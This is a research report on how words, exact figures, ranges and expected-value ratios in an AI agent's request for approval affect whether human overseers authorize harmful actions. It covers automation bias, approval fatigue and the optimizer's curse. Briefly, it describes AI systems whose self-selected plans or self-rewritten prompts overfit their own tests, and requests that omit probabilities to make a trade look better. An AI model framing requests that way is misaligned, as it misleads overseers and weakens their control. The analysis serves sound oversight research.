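# How precise numbers in AI risk estimates affect human approval of harmful actions

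## The question and the terms it needs

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task in many steps with little human direction. Developers often have it stop and ask a person for permission before a consequential step. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces part of this practice to autonomous weapons, where a person had to authorize what the machine proposed. Amazon's Bedrock Agents, one of the products described in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), either asks the user to confirm an action or hands control back so that a person can change it first. In this report, the overseer is the person who can approve, refuse or delay an action, and an authorization is a decision to let a harmful action go ahead.

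A request to do harm may come with figures, such as "0.83% chance of disaster" or "one death to save a thousand". The question is whether such figures make authorization more likely, and when they should. The estimates at issue are ones that an AI produces about some danger in the world, such as a fire or an attack. (People also speak of "AI risk estimates" when they mean the danger that AI itself poses, which is a different subject.)

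### One request in six forms

In an invented case, an AI monitoring a chemical plant detects a fault and asks the duty officer to approve venting gas. The gas will kill one worker, who cannot get out in time. Venting will certainly prevent an explosion that might otherwise happen and would kill 1,000 people. The AI has estimated the chance of an explosion without venting, and the officer could read that estimate in any of six forms.

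| What the officer reads | What it gives | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| "unlikely but possible" | a verbal probability, meaning a word or phrase for a chance | any figure |
| "about 1%" | a rounded number | how firm the estimate is |
| "0.83%" | an exact number | how firm the estimate is |
| "between 0.05% and 2%" | a lower and an upper value | which values in between are likelier |
| "8.3 expected lives saved for one lost" | the chance and the stakes, multiplied together | each of them separately |
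| "one to save a thousand" | the stakes | the chance |

Every row could come from the same analysis, but "one to save a thousand" leaves out the probability of the explosion. That description would be fair if the explosion were certain. At a probability of 0.83%, it makes the trade look about 120 times better than it is.

### Five differences that people run together

Suppose the officer refuses after reading "unlikely but possible" but would have approved after reading "0.83%". Several things differ between the two estimates, and they need separate names because the use of a number may not be what changed the decision.

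Quantification means stating a chance as a number instead of a word. It is hard to study in isolation because the word and the number seldom convey the same chance. In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017), Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser gave national security officials invented proposals, such as a hostage rescue, with the chances either in words or in percentages. One version said it was "possible, though unlikely" that the raid would hurt civilians, and the other put the chance at 35%. A duty officer who takes "unlikely but possible" to mean 35% has in mind a chance about forty times the AI's estimate of 0.83%. Ordinary English has few words for a chance that low. Friedman and colleagues quote averages that Mosteller and Youtz drew from earlier studies, in which "unlikely" means about 16% and even "almost never" means about 3%.

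"Possible" is even more ambiguous. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) notes that some readers take it as close to zero and others as close to fifty-fifty. When asked to turn the word into a number from 0 to 100, the 19 language models in the study averaged about 51, compared with about 37 for people. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites research in which the same phrase signalled a greater likelihood when the consequences were more severe, so "unlikely" may suggest a higher probability when it describes a thousand deaths than when it describes a broken valve.

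Exactness is how finely someone states a figure, so "0.83%" is more exact than "about 1%". An exact figure can be justified. An American roulette wheel has 38 pockets, so a ball lands in any given one 2.63% of the time. False precision occurs when a number is more exact than its evidence supports. LibreTexts' *Being Pseudoprecise* illustrates it with Mark Twain, who gave the age of the Mississippi as 1,000,003 years because a geologist had told him "a million" three years earlier. MDedge, a medical news site, gives the example of journals that print 16.67% when 2 of 12 patients had some finding, although a third patient with the finding would have made it 25%. The plant's figure could arise in the same way. If the AI found one explosion in the records of 120 similar faults, the rate would be 0.83%, and a second explosion would have doubled it.

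People can keep repeating figures like this after others have objected to them. *Implications of excessive precision for risk comparisons* examines five much-cited publications that compared risks. Critics of each argued that contradictory comparisons were at least as plausible, given the limits of the data, and one critique led to a withdrawal. Later writers still repeated original findings uncritically.

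The number of digits in an estimate is separate from its quality. The usual test of quality is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), which tests language models on football results, gives the example that outcomes a model puts at 60% should occur about 60% of the time. Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, as defined in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026), so one night at the plant can neither confirm nor refute an estimate of 0.83%. A thousand such nights would bring about eight explosions if the true chance is 0.83% and ten if it is 1%, and random variation could easily hide a difference that small. Hardly anyone will have enough records of events this rare to justify the second decimal.

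An officer would want more than calibration. If one fault in 120 leads to an explosion, an AI that gives a 0.83% risk for every fault is perfectly calibrated, but its estimate doesn't help the officer judge whether tonight's fault is more or less dangerous than usual.

A range estimate such as "between 0.05% and 2%" shows how loosely the evidence fixes the chance. At the bottom of that range, venting would kill more people than it saves on average, a possibility that "about 1%" leaves out. It is hard to guess how a range affects approval. Many people show ambiguity aversion, a preference for acting on known probabilities over unknown ones. Friedman and colleagues describe a common worry about "illusions of rigor", that numbers look more solid than words and so may make officials readier to act. By that reasoning, a range should make an overseer hesitate. But in the hostage case the unknown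 chances came with acting, whereas at the plant the unknown chance comes with refusing, because venting has a certain result. Ambiguity aversion could therefore push the officer towards approval.

The size of the stakes is a further variable. Expected value is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability: a rescue with a 10% chance of saving 50 people, and otherwise no effect, has an expected value of five lives. Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond killing one to save five*, build on this to define an expected ratio for cases in which saving some people means killing others:

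expected ratio = (lives saved × chance of saving them) ÷ (lives ended × chance of ending them)

The ratio for the venting request is 8.3. It would also be 8.3 if the explosion threatened ten people and had an 83% chance of happening. An officer who goes by expected value would treat the two requests alike, but one who thinks mainly of the thousand people at risk would not. Researchers cannot distinguish between these officers with an experiment that offers people only "one to save a thousand".

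The last difference is whether a human or an AI supplies the figure, and none of the six forms shows which. The officer might treat "0.83%" in a safety engineer's note quite differently from the same figure on the AI's screen. The main reason to expect a difference is automation bias, a tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. For example, the officer shows automation bias by approving on the AI's figure without glancing at the gauge on the desk, which shows the pressure falling. Relying on an AI with a good record after a proper check doesn't count as automation bias.

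The EU's AI Act names automation bias and requires providers of high-risk systems to enable overseers to "remain aware" of it, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that it is the only psychological bias in the Act, although it is older than AI and well documented in aviation. Mitchell and colleagues describe two other pressures to approve. The first is a kind of anchoring, in which people agree more readily with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own view. The second is approval fatigue, in which overseers who face one request after another stop paying close attention to what they approve. Both can occur when a request contains no numbers, so a high approval rate for requests with exact figures from an AI would not by itself show that the figures caused it.

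### Needless harm and needless refusal

Officials in East Palestine, Ohio, faced a similar decision in February 2023, with people in the AI's place. A train had derailed, and fire had heated four of its five tank cars of vinyl chloride, a carcinogen. The railway, Norfolk Southern, and its contractors believed the chemical was polymerizing, a reaction that gives off heat, and feared this would make a tank explode. They urged the local incident commander to let them blow the cars open and burn the contents, which would send toxic smoke over the area. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Norfolk Southern Railway Derailment and Subsequent Hazardous Materials Release*, the commander had 13 minutes to decide and heard only one viewpoint. Experts from the chemical's manufacturer had concluded that no polymerization was occurring, but nobody told the commander.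 Four of the five cars had been at about room temperature for hours.

The commander approved the burn. The NTSB's *Failed Wheel Bearing Caused Norfolk Southern Train Derailment in East Palestine, Ohio* (2024) reports that investigators later found the burn unnecessary and the information behind it incomplete and misleading. Those who made the decision say that what they knew that day led them to believe an explosion was probably imminent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Rail company botched decision to blow open vinyl chloride cars in Ohio* (2024).

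"Probably imminent" is a verbal probability, and a number might well have helped. The federal database of hazardous-materials incidents has only five reports since 1971 of stabilized vinyl chloride polymerizing, all filed by Norfolk Southern for these cars. A commander who knew there were no other reports would have had a reason to ask for more time. The case is therefore a warning about approving harm too easily, but hardly an argument against using numbers.

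The opposite mistake is harder to see. If 0.83% is right, an officer who refuses to vent will get through more than 99 nights in 100 without an explosion, and the refusal will look wise. Over a thousand such nights, refusing would spare a thousand workers, but about 8,300 other people would die. Friedman and colleagues make the general point that caution is not always an improvement, because sometimes it is right to act on incomplete information.

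Whether refusing to vent is a mistake depends on one's ethics. Ryazanov and colleagues contrast two views on harming some people to save others. Absolutist deontology forbids it no matter how many people it would save, while threshold deontology allows it once enough good depends on it. An absolutist would say that no figure, in any form, should sway the officer. For someone who believes in a threshold, the figure may determine whether venting is permissible, so it needs to be accurate.

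A lower approval rate is therefore not necessarily better. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) uses the idea of appropriate reliance, which means accepting an AI's advice when it is correct and rejecting it when it is not. It also cites a finding that hedged answers made people less likely to accept AI advice without improving accuracy.

### What each kind of evidence can show

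We can use theory to work out how much a given probability should matter under a particular moral view, and what a rational overseer would do with a range of probabilities, but not to predict how a tired officer will react at three in the morning.

Researchers run controlled experiments in which they assign people at random to different versions of a request, so a difference in approval larger than chance would produce must come from the difference between the versions. The result applies only to what the versions varied. Friedman and colleagues compared words with percentages. Their percentages were all multiples of five and came from human analysts, so the experiment is evidence about quantification but not about exact figures or AI. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) had an AI in every condition and varied how finely it displayed its uncertainty, which changed how much people agreed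 with it and how much they checked. A typical study varies the form of a number, the size of the stakes or the presence of an AI, but seldom all three. The scenarios are also invented, so no real lives are at risk. Most of the evidence on the plant officer's problem is therefore indirect.

Accuracy measurements compare the probabilities an AI states with what then happens. They help show whether an overseer would be right to trust the figures, but they can be made without an overseer. They require many outcomes, so they are easier to make for football matches, which are played every week, than for plant explosions, which are rare.

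Studies of systems in use involve real stakes and real overseers, but many factors vary at once. The *Singapore Consensus* reports that two AI companies, Anthropic and Perplexity, have each identified approval fatigue as a core weakness of confirmation prompts. Their reports are useful evidence about approval in general, but they don't isolate the effect of a figure in the prompt. It is also hard to show that automation bias caused a bad approval. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that proving the bias requires knowing what the correct, unbiased decision would have been, which is difficult or impossible to establish for many decisions. East Palestine is unusual in this respect because investigators could examine the tank cars afterwards.

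## How a number could change a decision to allow harm

The duty officer at the chemical plant has to weigh one certain death against a possible thousand. If the chance of the thousand deaths is 0.83%, as the AI estimates, the harmful action would save an expected 8.3 lives for the one it ends.

That result depends on the 0.83% being accurate. If the evidence supports only a range of 0.05% to 2%, venting could save twenty people on average for the one it kills, at 2%, or kill two people for every one it saves, at 0.05%. The break-even chance of 0.1% lies inside that range, so reporting the range could reverse a decision that "0.83%" seems to settle.

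How the officer should use the figure depends on the officer's ethics. The table gives the verdicts of an expected-value maximizer, a threshold deontologist who allows killing once the expected ratio is above 9, and an absolutist.

| Chance of explosion | Expected ratio | Expected-value maximizer | Threshold of 9 | Absolutist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.5 | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| 0.1% | 1 | either | refuse | refuse |
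| 0.83% | 8.3 | approve | refuse | refuse |
| 1% | 10 | approve | approve | refuse |
| 2% | 20 | approve | approve | refuse |

### Maximizing expected value

An officer who maximizes expected value needs to know little more than whether the chance is above or below the break-even point of 0.1%. Estimates of "0.83%" and "about 1%" lead to the same decision, since both are far above that point.

Even the range matters less to this officer than it first appears, provided some values in it are likelier than others, because expected value depends on the average of the possible chances, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the officer is 97% sure that the chance is 0.05% and thinks there is a 3% probability that it is 2%. The average is still just over 0.1%, so venting still has a slightly higher expected value.

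The decision is harder if the officer has no basis for weighting the values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes three kinds of answer. The first is that there is no fact about which option is right, because neither has the higher expected value across the whole range. The second is that the officer may do either, because each option has the higher expected value somewhere in the range. The third uses ambiguity aversion to choose between the options. A simple rule of this kind compares the worst cases. Refusing leads to 20 expected deaths at worst and venting leads to one, so the officer should vent. The same rule would forbid venting if the uncertainty were about the gas, for example if it might kill anywhere from one to thirty people in the houses downwind.

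### Small errors near a threshold

A small error in the estimate can change a threshold deontologist's decision. An officer with a threshold of 9 must reject venting if the estimate is "0.83%" but may approve it if the estimate is "about 1%", even though the second figure may just be the first one rounded. If the AI took its figure from one explosion in 120 similar faults, ten fewer uneventful faults in the records would have made the rate 0.91% and the ratio 9.1, enough to permit venting. Small errors don't matter when the ratio is far from the threshold. An officer who requires a ratio of 50 would need a 5% chance of explosion, which is above the whole range, and could refuse without a more precise estimate.

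An officer could also set the threshold as a difference instead of a ratio. Ryazanov and colleagues also define an expected difference, which is expected lives saved minus expected lives ended. For the venting request it is 7.3. If the explosion threatened 10,000 people and the gas would kill ten, the ratio would still be 8.3 but the difference would be 73. An officer who requires a net gain of at least 50 expected lives would refuse the first request and approve the second.

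Philosophers have struggled to say where a threshold should be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* asks why the threshold for torturing an innocent person should be a thousand lives and not nine hundred or two thousand. On a "sliding scale" version, the threshold rises with the seriousness of the wrong, which explains why it is higher for killing than for lying but still doesn't give a number. If an officer can only say that the ratio should be "somewhere between 5 and 20", the second decimal place of the AI's probability estimate is useless, because the doubt about the threshold is so much larger.

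Thresholds also give odd results when the number at risk is just below the line. The entry on deontology recounts Larry Alexander's argument that if a group at risk is one person short of the threshold, someone could deliberately endanger a bystander to reach it, and killing an innocent person to rescue them all might then be allowed. At the plant, with a threshold of 9 and a chance of 0.83%, calling 85 extra staff onto the site would make venting permissible. That seems absurd, which is a reason to doubt that a sharp threshold is the right theory. Someone who wants a particular answer could also get it by changing who counts as being at risk.

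Most threshold deontologists set a much higher threshold. If a killing is permissible only to save 1,000 or more people, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on uncertainty suggests modelling this by treating a killing as 1,000 times worse than letting someone die. At a 0.83% chance of explosion, venting would then be permissible only if about 120,000 or more people were in danger. A request to kill "one to save a thousand" appears to meet the standard exactly, but at that probability it falls short by a factor of 120. For an officer with a high threshold, leaving out the probability is therefore a far worse fault than stating it too precisely.

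### When the harm is itself uncertain

The 0.83% doesn't affect the absolutist's decision, because venting is certain to kill the worker. Most requests are less clear-cut. If the worker had a good chance of getting out, the absolutist couldn't simply forbid any action that might kill someone, since almost everything a person does carries some risk of that. Nobody thinks it is wrong to drive a friend to the airport just because a pedestrian might step into the road.

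An obvious fix is to forbid actions whose chance of killing an innocent person is above some limit, such as 0.1%. Any such limit is arbitrary, and it gives implausible results when risks add up. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith give the example of two skiers, each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. A marksman can stop them only by shooting them, which is permissible if they are acting deliberately but not if they are innocent. Suppose the limit is 10% and each skier has a 7% chance of being innocent. The marksman may then shoot either one. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is 13.5%, so shooting both is forbidden, at least if a single bullet would kill them both, and it is hard to believe that the number of bullets matters.

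An AI that sends requests all year would make this a practical problem. If each request carries a 0.09% chance of killing a bystander, each falls below a limit of 0.1%, but after a thousand approvals the chance of at least one death is about 59%. Some deontologists reply that the limit should apply to each potential victim separately, so that a thousand small risks to a thousand different people are acceptable. Michael Huemer objects that, under this rule, exposing a great many people to a risk just under the limit is preferable to exposing one person to a risk just over it, even when a death among the many is almost guaranteed.

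Another approach gives killing a very large but finite weight and puts a ceiling on the value of saving lives. In the encyclopedia's example, saving any number of people is worth at most 100 units, and killing an innocent person counts as a loss of 1,000. Killing someone for certain is therefore never allowed, but a risk of up to 10% can be acceptable if enough lives are sure to be saved. Under these weights, a 0.83% chance of saving the thousand people at the plant is worth at most 0.83 units, so the officer could accept a risk to the worker of no more than 0.083%. This kind of absolutist needs both of the AI's probabilities, and the one about the worker must be accurate to a few hundredths of a percentage point.

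Some deontologists reject such calculations altogether. In *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, Tenenbaum looks for an alternative to theories in which the restrictions on harming interact with probabilities. One motive is that recklessly endangering someone seems to wrong them even if no harm follows. Multiplying harms by their probabilities does not obviously account for that wrong.

### Whether to wait

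The choice so far has been between venting and refusing, but an overseer can often delay and find out more. When delay is possible, the width of the range matters even to someone who maximizes expected value.

Suppose the AI's 0.83% estimate is an average over two possibilities. There is a 60% chance that a gauge is faulty, in which case the risk of explosion is only 0.05%, and a 40% chance that the fault is real and the risk is 2%. An engineer can find out which by inspecting the valve.

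- Venting now costs 1 life.
- Refusing and doing nothing costs 8.3 expected lives.
- Inspecting first costs 0.7 expected lives. If the gauge is faulty, the officer refuses and 0.5 people die on average (0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3). If the fault is real, the officer vents and one person dies (0.4 × 1 = 0.4).

The inspection therefore saves an average of 0.3 lives, as long as the plant doesn't explode before it is finished. If the risk of explosion is constant over a twelve-hour night, the inspection is worth doing only if it takes less than about 27 minutes.

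If that 0.83% instead came from thousands of well-documented faults and no inspection could improve on it, the same officer's best choice would be to vent at once. The two situations give the same probability and the same expected ratio but call for different actions, so an officer who reads only "0.83%" can't tell whether to wait. Friedman and colleagues describe the general trade-off, in which gathering more information takes resources and the delay has its own disadvantages. At East Palestine the information would have been easy to get, since the chemical manufacturer's experts had already reached their conclusion and the commander only needed to hear it.

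### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

An AI that asks for permission may have compared many plans first. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that someone who always picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if none of the estimates is biased.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, goes through their simplest case. Three options all have a true value of zero. Each estimate is the true value plus a random error with a standard deviation of one, and the errors are independent. Anyone who picks an option without looking at the estimates will find that its estimate is correct on average. But the option with the highest estimate is the one with the luckiest error, and the highest of three such errors averages 0.85. With four options the figure is 1.03, and with ten it is 1.54. For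 any number n, *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives a formula that amounts to this:

expected highest of n = n × ∫ x Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ φ(x) dx

Here φ is the bell curve and Φ(x) is the chance that a single draw falls below x. For 100 options the answer is about 2.5.

Suppose the AI at the plant considers 100 plans, none of which would save any lives on balance, and its estimates are typically off by three lives in either direction. The best-looking plan will appear to save about 7.5 lives. Venting, at 0.83%, appears to save 7.3. An officer should be much less impressed by that figure after learning that the AI picked venting from 100 plans than after learning that it considered only venting.

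The curse can occur even when the options aren't equally good, as Ben-Haim shows in a short proof. The chosen plan's estimate is at least as high as the truly best plan's, and its true value is no higher. So the chosen plan is overestimated by at least as much as the truly best plan, whose overestimate averages zero. Real differences between the options do shrink the effect, because the best one is then more likely to get the highest estimate, but they shrink it less than the 2006 paper reported. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) fixed an error in their simulation, which raised the expected disappointment for three options spaced one standard deviation apart from 0.22 to 0.54.

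If the AI has the chance of explosion wrong, the same error applies to all 100 plans and doesn't favour one over another, though the officer still bears its consequences. The curse comes from errors specific to each plan, such as a wrong guess at how many people a particular venting route would expose.

An AI can also produce overestimates without comparing plans if it reports only the ones that look good. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, calculate the size of this effect for a single option that is truly harmful by one standard deviation of the estimate's error. The option will look beneficial about 16% of the time, and in those cases the estimate is too high by 1.53 standard deviations on average. An overseer who sees only the requests that passed the AI's own test is seeing estimates selected in this way.

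The standard remedy is to move each estimate towards the value expected beforehand, and to move it further when the estimates are noisier. If the true values of plans vary around an average of zero with a standard deviation of one life, and the errors have a standard deviation of three, then the best guess is the raw estimate multiplied by 1² ÷ (1² + 3²), or one tenth. A plan that appears to save 7.3 lives should count as saving 0.73. Smith and Winkler proved that choosing by values corrected in this way removes the optimizer's curse. Ben-Haim asks where the numbers for the correction would come from, which is a fair question for rare accidents.

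Raw estimates can be unbiased but badly calibrated. They are unbiased if, for plans of a given true value, the errors average out to zero. They are calibrated if, among plans with a given estimate, the true values average out to that estimate. The remedy turns unbiased estimates into calibrated ones.

Even then, calibration on past cases may not carry over to the case that an optimizer picks. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, simulated a program that assigns refugees to cities to raise employment. They built the simulation so that no assignment could do better than a random one. The usual method of evaluation, which relies on a model's predictions for the new assignments, still produced estimated gains of around 60%. They also show that false gains can appear even when the model is accurate and calibrated on past placements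 and separate data are used for choosing and evaluating assignments. This happens because the optimizer favours unusual placements where the model's predictions happen to be too high. Of 55 papers in *Management Science* that reported such improvements, 53 used this method of evaluation.

Systems that act on their own estimates show the same pattern. Hu and Tang had language models rewrite their own instructions and keep any version that scored higher on a small test. With 16 test questions, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points above the accuracy on fresh questions, and with 256 it was 1 to 5 points above. In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) studied a simulated robot arm that compares 256 possible plans at each step, using a scoring model trained on human preferences. When the planner searched hard for the highest score, the arm failed to open a drawer in all 20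 runs. Without any search, the simple policy it started from opened the drawer in all 10 runs. Across the study's tasks, the scoring models had agreed with 75% to 97% of held-out preference labels, some from people and some from a simulated judge, so a respectable test result did not prevent failure. These experiments varied test size and search strength, and had no overseer or victims. They offer evidence about whether an AI's figures deserve trust, but don't show whether people trust them.

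### Tiny chances of vast benefits

Another objection to deciding by expected ratios is that it can justify killing someone for a tiny chance of a huge benefit. Suppose an AI asks to kill one person because there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that this will save a hundred trillion future lives. The expected ratio is 100, twelve times the ratio at the plant. Philosophers use "fanaticism" to mean the view that a large enough prize can outweigh any certain good, however small the chance of winning it. Setting a threshold for the expected ratio does not solve the problem, because large enough stakes will meet any threshold.

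Small chances add up, which is a problem for the reply that one should ignore chances below some cutoff. An officer who ignored every chance under 1% would never vent, and over many such nights the explosions would kill far more people than the refusals to vent spared. With a lower cutoff, the decision can depend on how the danger is described. If the explosion could start at any of ten valves, each with a chance of about 0.083%, an officer using a cutoff of 0.1% would ignore each valve separately, even though the total chance of an explosion is about 0.83%.

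Another reply is that the value of saving lives has an upper limit. This blocks the argument, but it implies that saving one person matters less if others have already been saved, which few people believe.

There is also a serious case for accepting fanaticism. Someone might have to choose between helping one person picked at random from a million and taking a one-in-a-million chance of helping all of them, with a slightly larger benefit for each. Each person has the same chance of being helped either way but would benefit more from the gamble, so refusing it seems perverse, even though it will almost certainly help no one. But anyone who accepts fanaticism must prefer some gambles to every one of their possible outcomes, and will sometimes give something up to avoid learning new information. The entry on uncertainty leaves the dispute open.

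An overseer can make some progress without resolving it by questioning the probability. The plant's 0.83% could come from a count of faults, but no one could use records to distinguish a chance of one in a trillion from one in a quadrillion, even though the second would cut the expected ratio from 100 to 0.1. The correction for noise should be very large for an estimate this uncertain, and larger still if the AI found the scenario by searching through many. However, this reply works only if the overseer's doubts grow at least as fast as the stakes, and whoever writes the request can always claim higher stakes.

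### Rival predictions about people

None of this says what people do when a number appears in a request. There are several plausible mechanisms, and they disagree.

The most familiar worry is that numbers create an illusion of rigor, which Friedman and colleagues divide into three predictions. First, numbers might make people more willing to act because the evidence looks firmer. They compare this to a jury, which is supposed to require reliable evidence as well as a high probability of guilt, and to the invasion of Iraq, before which officials gave the impression of solid intelligence when the judgments depended on circumstantial evidence and questionable informants. Second, numbers might strengthen people's reactions to the estimate, so that good odds win more support and bad odds less. Third, numbers might make people less willing to wait for more information, which at the plant would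 mean skipping an inspection worth 0.3 lives. All three predictions compare numbers with words, and the results of Friedman and colleagues' own experiments went against all three.

How exact the number is may also matter. People normally give a figure like 0.83% only if they have measured or calculated something, so a listener may take the decimals as a sign of knowledge. If this drives approval, "0.83%" should be more persuasive than "about 1%", even though both are numbers and differ little. Decimals are a much weaker sign of knowledge when they come from an AI, because a program can easily print any number of them, but an overseer may still trust them out of habit.

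Ambiguity aversion predicts a different pattern, because the uncertain risk comes from acting in a hostage rescue but from refusing at the plant. A precise number should make people more willing to approve the raid. At the plant, "0.83%" should make people more willing to refuse to vent than "between 0.05% and 2%" would, so approval should fall. Because the illusion of rigor and ambiguity aversion predict the same effect for the raid but different effects for the plant, requests like the plant's are a better test of which one is influencing people's decisions.

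Numbers might also reveal doubt that words hide. When General Stanley McChrystal recommended sending 40,000 more soldiers to Afghanistan in 2009, the report to President Obama said that this offered "the best prospect for success". Friedman and colleagues point out that the best prospect might still be poor, and that the report didn't address whether the improvement justified sending the soldiers. A percentage would have made that hard to overlook. If so, numbers should lower support for risky actions and make people more inclined to wait. At the plant, "0.83%" makes it clear that the worker would die for nothing in more than 99 cases out of 100.

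Finally, people may find a number offensive. The psychologist Philip Tetlock uses the term "taboo trade-offs" for choices that set something people hold sacred, such as a human life, against something ordinary, such as money. People tend to respond with outrage and refuse to do the calculation. Tetlock distinguishes these from "tragic trade-offs", which have something sacred on both sides. People find those painful but legitimate to think through. The venting request sets lives against lives, so it should count as tragic, and most officers should be willing to weigh it. That could change if the AI added that venting would also save $40 million of equipment. If officers then refused as often at a ratio of 20 as at a ratio of 2, the most likely explanation would be that they were rejecting the trade itself, and a better estimate would not change their minds.

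## Experiments with officers and clinicians on words, percentages and frequencies

Military officers approve raids, and psychiatrists approve holding people in hospital against their will. Both have to decide whether an estimate justifies hurting someone, and researchers have run experiments with both groups. In each experiment, people read about much the same case, but the chances were stated in different forms: words, percentages, or frequencies such as "20 out of 100". Some experiments also varied how high the chances were. None set out to vary the number of lives at stake, and none used an estimate supplied by an AI.

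### Words against percentages in military decisions

Friedman and colleagues recruited 407 students at two American military colleges to test the worry about illusions of rigor. Most were lieutenant colonels, colonels or naval officers of similar rank, and a quarter were civilians from intelligence agencies, the State Department and similar bodies. Another 1,458 people were paid a small fee to take the survey online.

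Like the online respondents, 208 officials judged three invented proposals: a raid to free hostages, a drone strike, and aid to local forces fighting an insurgency. Each proposal had a pessimistic, a neutral and an optimistic version. In the hostage case, for example, the chance that the hostages were at the suspected compound was 50%, 65% or 80%. The researchers randomly assigned people to read all the chances either as percentages or as words from a seven-step scale running from "remote" to "almost certainly". Respondents then used seven-point scales to rate their support for the action and their support for waiting for more information.

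The table shows how much percentages changed support for the action compared with words. A minus sign means less support with percentages, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant difference (p < 0.05).

| Group and proposal | Pessimistic | Neutral | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials, hostage raid | −0.44 | −0.92* | −0.19 |
| Officials, drone strike | +0.13 | −0.55 | +0.16 |
| Officials, aid | +0.23 | +0.19 | −0.36 |
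| Online, hostage raid | −0.78* | −0.98* | −0.29* |
| Online, drone strike | −0.38* | −0.86* | +0.18 |
| Online, aid | −0.13 | −0.45* | −0.27 |

Eight of the nine online differences were negative, and overall online support was 0.45 points lower with percentages. If numbers made people readier to act, most of these differences would be positive. Ambiguity aversion would also make most of them positive, since a percentage is less vague than a word.

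Percentages also did not strengthen people's reactions to good and bad odds. They did not significantly raise support for any optimistic proposal, and online, the neutral proposals lost the most support (0.75 points, compared with 0.39 for the pessimistic ones and 0.16 for the optimistic ones). People who read percentages were also more willing to wait.

The other 199 officials read only the neutral version of the hostage case. Their average support for the raid was 5.33 with words and 4.52 with percentages, and for waiting it was 3.14 with words and 4.11 with percentages. Each difference is about half a standard deviation. Even with percentages, officials on average still leaned slightly towards the raid. The survey asked for a degree of support, so it can't show how many officials would have switched from approving to refusing.

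### How far the finding reaches

Among the first 208 officials, percentages lowered support by only 0.10 points on average across all the proposals, which could easily be chance. The p-value of 0.49 implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.4 to +0.2, so these officials probably reacted less than the online respondents did. This may be partly because the officials also took another survey, some of them beforehand, in which they estimated dozens of probabilities in their assigned format.

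The evidence that numbers make officials more cautious therefore comes mostly from one version of one case. The evidence for that version is strong because support was lower with numbers in three separate samples, by 0.92 points among the first officials, 0.81 among the second group and 0.98 online. The format hardly affected the officials' average reactions to the drone strike and the aid proposal, and a request from an AI could resemble either of those as easily as the raid.

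A simple explanation for the hostage result is that the words and the percentages conveyed different probabilities. The researchers converted each word to a percentage by taking the midpoint of its range on the seven-step scale and rounding to a multiple of five. People don't usually read the words that way. The last column below gives Mosteller and Youtz's averages.

| What might happen | Word | Percentage shown | Usual reading of the word |
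|---|---|---|---|
| The hostages are at the compound | likely | 65% | 69% |
| If so, the raid frees them alive | very likely | 80% | 85% |
| ISIS wounds or kills US soldiers | even chance | 50% | 50% |
| The raid hurts civilians | unlikely | 35% | 16% |
| ISIS kills the hostages if the raid fails | almost certainly | 95% | 86% |

Anyone who read the words in the usual way would have seen a better plan than the percentages described. The chance of freeing the hostages is 52% by the percentages (0.65 × 0.80) and 59% by the usual readings. The chance that the raid fails and ISIS kills them is 46% by the percentages and 36% by the usual readings. The chance of hurting civilians is more than twice as high by the percentages. An official who cared only about the odds should therefore have supported the raid less after reading the percentages, even if the format had no psychological effect.

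It is unclear how much of the difference this explains. Officials who read words also saw the seven-step scale, on which "unlikely" is third from the bottom, just below "even chance", and that may have led them to interpret it as closer to 35%. A better experiment would first ask each official what percentages the words mean to them, then use those percentages. Without that step, the result is good evidence that replacing these words with their assigned percentages can lower support, but much weaker evidence that using numbers lowers support in itself.

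Percentages also make it easier to combine chances. "Likely" followed by "very likely" sounds reassuring, and many readers won't notice that the two together give the raid little better than an even chance of success. Friedman and colleagues considered whether percentages had confused people, but respondents who read percentages were, if anything, slightly more confident in their decisions. The researchers leave open whether the extra caution came from weighing the risks more carefully or from a dislike of basing decisions on numbers.

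The percentages were round, which is one reason not to apply the result directly to an AI's estimate of "0.83%". Another is that the analysts in the hostage case stressed that their judgments were subjective and based on incomplete information. Such a warning counters illusions of rigor, and an AI's request for approval may not include one.

### When the overseer supplies the number

An overseer also has to make estimates, such as how likely the AI is to be right or a gauge to be broken. In the second survey, Friedman and colleagues asked the 208 officials and 1,561 new online respondents how likely each of 35 statements about world affairs was to be true. Most were about facts, such as whether Russia's economy grew in 2014, and five were forecasts. Some respondents answered in percentages and others with the seven words.

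The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth, counting a true statement as 1 and a false one as 0. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50% every time gets 0.25. To compare the groups fairly, they reduced the percentages to the same seven levels as the words.

Officials who answered in percentages scored 14% worse than those who used words, and online respondents scored 11% worse. The cause was overconfidence. The officials' estimates were on average 26 percentage points away from 50% when they used percentages and 19 points away when they used words, even though percentages had made officials more cautious about a raid. The gap shrinks to 6% for the officials and 4% online if the words are scored using Mosteller and Youtz's readings. Respondents with better than median accuracy showed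 no significant gap, so the problem may be confined to weaker forecasters.

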